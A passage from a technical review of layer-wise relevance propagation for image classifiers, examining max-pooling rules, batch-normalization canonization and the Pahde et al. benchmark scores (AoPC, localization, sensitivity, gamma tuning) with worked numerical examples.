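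Larger windows make the arbitrariness worse. One can compute the maximum of four values by starting with one of them and adding the others in turn, each time with $m' = \text{ReLU}(x - m) + m$, where $m$ is the maximum so far and $x$ is the next value. Z-plus then assigns each value the amount by which it raised the maximum. If the values are added in the order 0, 1, 3, 4, they receive 0, 1, 2 and 1, so the second-largest value receives the most. If 4 comes first, it receives everything.

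Averaging over all 24 orders removes the dependence on order and gives 2.33, 1.33, 0.33 and 0. These are the Shapley values of the inputs, which SHAP estimates, with absent inputs set to zero. They lie between winner-take-all and proportional sharing, close to the generalized mean with $p = 2$. This gives some support to an intermediate split, but the support comes from averaging over the rewrites, not from any single one.

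### Missing experiments

No published experiment appears to change only the max pooling rule and measure the effect on the heatmaps. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* tested its method on a handwritten digit network that sums its detectors in groups of four. Total relevance matched the score, but this does not test max pooling, because proportional sharing is exact for sums. For photographs, the paper applied proportional sharing to CaffeNet and GoogleNet and evaluated a few heatmaps by eye, without comparing them to a winner-take-all version. In their ablations, Otsuki and colleagues varied the split at the skip connections and the rounding of the heatmap, but kept the same pooling rule.

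Until someone runs the comparison, the formulas can partly guide the choice. Winner-take-all suits composites based on LRP-0 or the epsilon rule with a small stabilizer, because it preserves agreement with gradient times input. Proportional sharing suits z-plus, because its derivation assumes that the layer above uses that rule.

The choice of rule for max pooling should matter more for VGG-16 than for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 has only one max pooling layer, and neighbouring positions in that layer's input are 2 pixels apart in the image, so the rule can shift relevance within a window by at most 4 pixels in each direction. The input to the last pooling layer of VGG-16 is a 14 × 14 map with positions 16 pixels apart. In a test that alters the image patch by patch, a 16-pixel shift can move relevance from one region to another, while the shifts in ResNet-50 would mostly stay inside a patch. A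 useful experiment would therefore start with VGG-16 and change the rule one pooling layer at a time.

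## What canonization does to faithfulness and other scores

Guillemot and colleagues compared merged and unmerged networks by looking at heatmaps. *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability via Model Canonization* (2022) used measurements instead, and reported that canonization improved rule-based explanations for a VGG-16 and a ResNet-18 with batch normalization. Pahde and colleagues then tested both architectures again, along with five others, and published scores for each network before and after canonization. Sebastian Lapuschkin is an author of both the 2022 paper and the Pahde study.

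### How the comparison worked

Pahde and colleagues explained each prediction with both the original and the canonized network. On ImageNet they used seven pretrained networks and up to 640 images from each of 50 randomly chosen classes. They then fine-tuned all seven architectures on Pascal VOC and four of them on MS COCO, and repeated the tests on those datasets. ImageNet photographs, unlike those in the other two datasets, tend to have the object in the middle, so a heatmap that always marked the centre would score well on localization there.

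The study covers three explanation methods that canonization can affect: the composites EpsilonPlus and Alpha2-Beta1, and Excitation Backprop. Excitation Backprop amounts to using the z-plus rule in every layer, so EpsilonPlus differs from it mainly in the fully connected layers.

A separate experiment used the Relation Network and CLEVR-XAI, a dataset of about 40,000 simple and 100,000 complex questions about artificial scenes. Each question comes with a mask of the objects needed to answer it. Unlike a photograph's label, the question at least determines which objects matter.

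The main measure of faithfulness is the area over the perturbation curve (AoPC). The program ranks the regions of an image by relevance, blurs them one after another, and records the class score after each step:

$$\text{AoPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big),$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, and $L$ is the number of steps. Suppose the score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The drops are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, so the AoPC is 0.4. If another heatmap ranks the same regions in a worse order and the score goes 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, the AoPC is 0.3.

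The other measures look at different properties of a heatmap.

| Measure | What it captures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether the total relevance of a random set of pixels predicts how much the output changes when they are replaced | higher |
| Relevance mass accuracy | The share of all relevance that lies inside the object's box or mask | higher |
| Relevance rank accuracy | If the object covers K pixels, the share of the K most relevant pixels that lie inside it | higher |
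| Sparseness | How few pixels hold most of the relevance | higher |
| Average sensitivity | How much the heatmap changes when the input changes slightly | lower |
| Random logit test | How similar the heatmap is to the one for a randomly chosen other class | lower |

### Faithfulness before and after

These are the AoPC values on ImageNet, with the original network first and the canonized network second.

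| Network | Excitation Backprop | EpsilonPlus | Alpha2-Beta1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.37 → 0.37 | 0.37 → 0.37 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.20 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.13 → 0.24 | 0.15 → 0.13 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.33 |
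| DenseNet-161 | 0.05 → 0.30 | 0.25 → 0.32 | 0.25 → 0.32 |

The AoPC rose in 13 of the 21 pairs, stayed the same in five, and fell in three. It rose clearly for both DenseNets with every method and slightly for VGG-16. For the ResNets, canonization made no visible difference to either LRP composite, and the only large gain was with Excitation Backprop on ResNet-50. That raised the score to only 0.36, and EpsilonPlus already reached 0.37 on the original network, so a user could have had the same benefit by switching to EpsilonPlus.

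Canonization raised AoPC most consistently with EpsilonPlus. On Pascal VOC and MS COCO, AoPC rose in nine of 11 comparisons and tied in the other two. It did not fall for any network on any of the three datasets. These results are not fully independent, because the fine-tuned networks started from pretrained weights.

Canonization made Alpha2-Beta1 worse on EfficientNets every time. Its AoPC on EfficientNet-B0 fell from 0.18 to 0.11 on Pascal VOC and from 0.21 to 0.11 on MS COCO, and on EfficientNet-B4 it fell from 0.12 to 0.08 on Pascal VOC. The combination of canonization and composite is at fault, because the composite had the highest AoPC of the three methods on the original EfficientNet-B0, at 0.29, and became the worst only after canonization. Pahde and colleagues conclude instead that the composite itself is a poor choice for this architecture. The published scores are not enough to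 explain why the combination fails.

Faithfulness correlation was close to zero for every method. On ImageNet its highest value was 0.09, for VGG-16 with EpsilonPlus on the original network, and canonization lowered this to 0.08 while the AoPC rose. For DenseNet-121 it raised the correlation from 0.01 to 0.03. For the EfficientNets the correlation was about zero throughout, and Pahde and colleagues found that replacing the pixels had not changed these networks' outputs. They used larger perturbations on Pascal VOC to get more meaningful values, but the highest was still 0.05. Scores this low cannot distinguish good explanations from bad ones, so the case for better faithfulness rests on the AoPC.

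### Localization, and why it improves more than faithfulness

The next table shows the other ImageNet scores for EpsilonPlus.

| Network | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Sparseness | Average sensitivity | Random logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.51 → 0.62 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
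| ResNet-50 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.57 → 0.67 | 0.15 → 0.18 | 0.61 → 0.60 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.56 → 0.76 | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.14 → 0.23 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.63 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.48 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.70 → 0.74 | 0.64 → 0.66 | 0.62 → 0.18 | 0.36 → 0.47 |

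Mass accuracy rose for every network, including on Pascal VOC and MS COCO. Alpha2-Beta1 gained even more on VGG-16, from 0.65 to 0.77. The exceptions are on EfficientNet-B0, where mass accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.73 with Alpha2-Beta1 and to 0.72 with Excitation Backprop. Pahde and colleagues discuss only the drop with Alpha2-Beta1.

Rank accuracy hardly changed for the first four networks in the table. It depends only on how the pixels rank by relevance, while mass accuracy and sparseness also depend on the size of the values. If an object pixel has a relevance of 3 and a background pixel has 1, the mass accuracy is 0.75. Squaring both values raises it to 0.9 without changing their order or adding information about the network. The AoPC also depends on order, but of regions. So for VGG-16 and the ResNets, canonization mostly increased the contrast of the heatmaps and changed the ranking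 only slightly.

The CLEVR-XAI results show how easily contrast affects mass accuracy. Each pixel has three colour channels, whose relevances must be combined into one number. Pahde and colleagues tried both summing the squares of the positive values and taking the largest value. For simple questions and the original network, their LRP composite had a mass accuracy of 0.75 with the squares and 0.34 with the largest value, while rank accuracy was 0.70 and 0.71. Canonization raised the two mass accuracies to 0.83 and 0.46 and left both rank accuracies unchanged. The method of combining colours therefore affected mass accuracy several times more than canonization did.

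For complex questions, the same composite improved on both measures. With the squares, rank accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.63 and mass accuracy from 0.79 to 0.86, while AoPC rose only from 0.45 to 0.46. This is the study's best evidence that canonization can also move the most relevant pixels onto the right objects in a network other than a DenseNet or EfficientNet.

On the same questions, canonization lowered Excitation Backprop's rank accuracy from 0.66 to 0.62 and its mass accuracy from 0.82 to 0.77. The composite used for the Relation Network also applies z-plus nearly everywhere, but at the first convolution it uses a rule designed for inputs with a limited range. This one difference seems to decide whether canonization helps or hurts localization.

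### Sensitivity to noise and to the class

Canonized DenseNets gave much more stable heatmaps. With EpsilonPlus, the average sensitivity of DenseNet-121 fell from 0.63 to 0.19, and the largest change over the sampled perturbations fell from 1.23 to 0.21. On Pascal VOC, average sensitivity fell less, from 0.63 to 0.50.

The other five networks became slightly more sensitive with EpsilonPlus on ImageNet. EfficientNet-B0 increased the most, from 0.12 to 0.21. Sensitivity mostly fell with Excitation Backprop. Low sensitivity is not always desirable, since a heatmap that ignored the image would be perfectly stable.

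Some instability also comes from the network rather than the LRP rules. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* added noise with a standard deviation of only $10^{-5}$ to photographs and ran them through a VGG-16. The output score changed by about $5\cdot 10^{-6}$, but 176 of the 13.6 million ReLUs switched on or off, and a different input became the largest in 2,785 max pooling windows. Under winner-take-all, each of those windows sends its relevance to a different input, and merging batch normalization does not prevent this.

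For the two LRP composites on ImageNet, canonization made the heatmaps of different classes more alike in seven of 14 comparisons in the random logit test and less alike in six. Similarity rose most for the DenseNets. With Excitation Backprop, the heatmaps were nearly identical whatever the class, with similarity scores up to 1.00, so canonization could make little difference.

Pahde and colleagues attribute the increases to canonized heatmaps focusing more on the object, which makes them look similar whichever class is being explained. This fits the results for the DenseNets and for VGG-16 with Alpha2-Beta1, but not for EfficientNet-B4 or VGG-16 with EpsilonPlus, where localization improved and the heatmaps of different classes became less alike. Where the explanation does hold, the similarity is a drawback for someone asking why an image was classified as a dog and not a wolf, because they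 need the two heatmaps to differ even if both animals would occupy the same pixels.

With canonization, class sensitivity on Pascal VOC rose, which is worse, for four of the seven networks under the EpsilonPlus composite and fell for one. This is hard to reconcile with the summary in the paper's appendix, which describes class sensitivity as generally improved for both composites.

### What the original networks did with batch normalization

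All these comparisons depend on how LRP handled the normalization layers in the models without canonization. Pahde and colleagues do not say how, but their composites have no rule for these layers, so Zennit most likely applied the plain gradient, which multiplies relevance by the scale $s$.

The plain gradient is a weak baseline because it multiplies each channel's relevance by the channel's batch normalization scale, which depends partly on how large the convolution's weights happen to be. Suppose two channels each have a relevance of 1 after normalization, with scales of 0.5 and 2 and no intercept. Under the z-plus rule, merging passes 1 unit through each channel to the layer below. The plain gradient passes 0.5 and 2, so the second channel counts four times as much as the first. These factors multiply along a path. If two paths through the 13 convolutions of a VGG-16 differed by a factor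 of only 1.2 at each layer, one would end up with almost 11 times the weight of the other.

Paths through a DenseNet also differ in length, since relevance can either take a skip connection past a layer or go through its two normalizations. If each layer doubled the relevance passing through it, a path through ten layers would outweigh a path around them by a factor of 1,024. This could explain why the heatmaps of the original DenseNets concentrated on small groups of pixels that had little to do with the prediction, as Pahde and colleagues observed, and why they changed so much under slight noise. Nobody seems to have checked this explanation against the stored scales.

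Pass-through would also remove these factors, without changing the network. Under z-plus, pass-through and merging differ for a VGG-16 only where merged biases are positive or scales are negative, so the VGG-16's gain of 0.03 could come from those differences, from removing the plain gradient, or from both. The AoPC test is missing pass-through as a third treatment, which would take only one extra rule in Zennit.

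Pahde and colleagues write that ResNets, EfficientNets and DenseNets need an additional canonizer to make their skip connections visible, but they do not say whether the original networks also had it. If the original networks lacked it, each ResNet addition passed its full relevance to both branches. The comparison then changed the treatment of both the additions and the normalization, and the ties for the ResNets could hide two opposing effects.

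### Canonization and the choice of gamma

Pahde and colleagues also searched for good settings of the gamma rule on a VGG-13 with batch normalization. They divided the layers into four groups: convolutions 1 to 3, 4 to 7 and 8 to 10, and the fully connected layers. Each group could take a gamma of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10. That makes $6^4 = 1{,}296$ combinations, or 2,592 when each is tested with and without canonization.

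Gamma in the first three convolutions largely determined how sensitive the heatmaps were to noise, while gamma in the fully connected layers had the most influence on class sensitivity. For faithfulness, canonization strongly changed which gamma was best in the first three convolutions. Among the best and worst heatmaps shown for canonized networks, those with a high gamma in the lowest layers also scored better on faithfulness, localization and sparseness, because a high gamma there reduces noise.

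The formulas give one reason why canonization should change the best gamma. Take a neuron whose contributions are 3 and −2.9, so its weighted sum is 0.1. The normalization has a scale of 1 and an intercept of 1.9, which brings the output to 2, and the neuron's relevance is also 2. Without merging, the convolution divides by its own small sum:

| Gamma in the unmerged convolution | Input 1 | Input 2 |
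|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −58 |
| 0.25 | 8.8 | −6.8 |
| 10 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

In the merged layer, the denominator at $\gamma = 0$ is the full output of 2, and the inputs receive 3 and −2.9. Without canonization, a neuron can have a large relevance and a tiny denominator, so a high gamma is needed to keep the quotient from exploding. Merging removes this problem because the rule then divides by the same sum that the ReLU receives. A gamma tuned on an unmerged network may be larger than the merged one needs.

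Each point on the published curves is an average over all 216 combinations of settings from the other three groups. The best value on a curve may therefore not belong to the best overall combination. A user who wants the best combination would have to compare the combinations individually.

The best setting also differed between measures, and the resulting heatmaps for the same image look different. Because canonization does not help on every measure for every network, Pahde and colleagues treat it as one more option to tune. This is a weaker position than the argument from implementation invariance, and the two can conflict. A user who tunes by AoPC would leave EfficientNet-B0 unmerged with Alpha2-Beta1, but under the invariance argument they should merge the layers and change the composite.

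### From better scores to better explanations

AoPC is well suited to comparing a network's heatmaps before and after canonization, because both versions of the network give the same outputs and any difference in score must come from the heatmaps. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) point out in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* that tests which delete regions step by step cannot compare explanations of different models, because differences in the models' confidence can alter the result. So one cannot conclude from the values of 0.39 and 0.33 that VGG-16 is easier to explain than DenseNet-121.

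The blurring is a bigger concern. A network trained on normal photographs may lose confidence in a partly blurred one because it looks strange, not because important information is gone. Hesse and colleagues measured a similar effect by setting single patches to zero. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% on normal images to 41.9% when they zeroed the most harmful patch. After they fine-tuned the network on images with random patches missing, its accuracy fell from 76.9% to 54.0%. The loss shrank from 34 points to 23, so about a third of the original loss came from the images being unfamiliar. Blurring is probably milder than zeroing, but Pahde and colleagues used only blurring, so it is unclear whether their AoPC ranking would hold under another perturbation.

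The shape of the altered area can also carry information. If a heatmap follows the outline of a bird and the program blurs exactly that area, the network may still use the outline to classify the image as a bird. A sharper heatmap would then score worse because it is precise. This could lower the scores of canonized networks, whose heatmaps are often more concentrated.

Hesse and colleagues avoid both problems by fine-tuning the network on images with random patches deleted, then deleting one patch at a time and checking whether more relevant patches cause larger drops in the output. The test would suit canonization because a single fine-tuned network could supply the heatmaps with and without it.

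Localization has a different weakness, since a method can localize well while leaving out part of the computation. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* measured localization on grids of four pictures from different classes, as the share of positive relevance that fell on the right picture. On VGG-19 and ResNet-152, a gamma of up to 0.01 in the convolutions localized poorly, while higher values, including the z-plus limit, did well. The paper attributes this to the higher-gamma rules largely preserving the signs that relevance has at the last convolutional layer. The final heatmap then gets its localization from that layer, whatever negative evidence the earlier layers computed. Adding the two cancelling neurons described earlier makes these higher-gamma configurations fail badly.

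Pahde and colleagues report scores to two decimals without error bars, so a change from 0.35 to 0.36 could be anything from almost nothing to 0.02. The gains of 0.07 for the DenseNets, measured on thousands of images, are too large to be sampling noise. It is harder to judge how much the gains vary between trained networks, because each ImageNet result comes from a single trained copy of the architecture. Another VGG-16 could have different merged biases and a different gain.

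Binder and Samek, who helped invent LRP, co-wrote the study, which uses Zennit, software that Samek and Lapuschkin helped write. They have an interest in LRP working well on modern networks. But they published the cases where canonization made results worse, and they released their code, so others could repeat the tests with a different baseline.

### Comparisons by other groups

Only groups with ties to the developers of LRP appear to have published comparisons of scores with and without canonization, and none of these comparisons seems to date from 2025 or 2026. Independent groups have studied related questions.

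*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, merged batch normalization before all its LRP tests, so it has no unmerged results for comparison. It also tested the smoothing of gradient times input mentioned earlier on VGG-19 networks with and without batch normalization. Smoothing gave a systematic improvement only without batch normalization. The paper suggests that centring the activations makes the signs of individual contributions close to random, and that the real evidence ends up in the biases. Canonization cannot fix this, because merging does not change the function the network has learned, and so does not change gradient times input.

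Hesse and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained without batch normalization. Because it is a separately trained network, comparing it with a batch-normalized ResNet-50 can show how training with batch normalization affects explanations, but not how merging batch normalization into adjacent layers affects them. Their 23 explanation methods include LRP only in a version for vision transformers.

The 2026 studies compare rules and methods. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* used a plain VGG-16, which has no batch normalization to merge. *Playing the network backward* tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and found that the best method differed for almost every measure. On VGG-16, its own method localized best, with 0.685 against 0.613 for the epsilon rule, but the epsilon rule did best when the test altered pixels in order of relevance. On ResNet-50, the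 gamma rule did best on that test. Methods based on class activation maps or on perturbing the input did best on two other measures of localization. Because the ranking of methods depends so much on the measure, a gain of a few hundredths on one measure is weak evidence that a canonized network has a better explanation.
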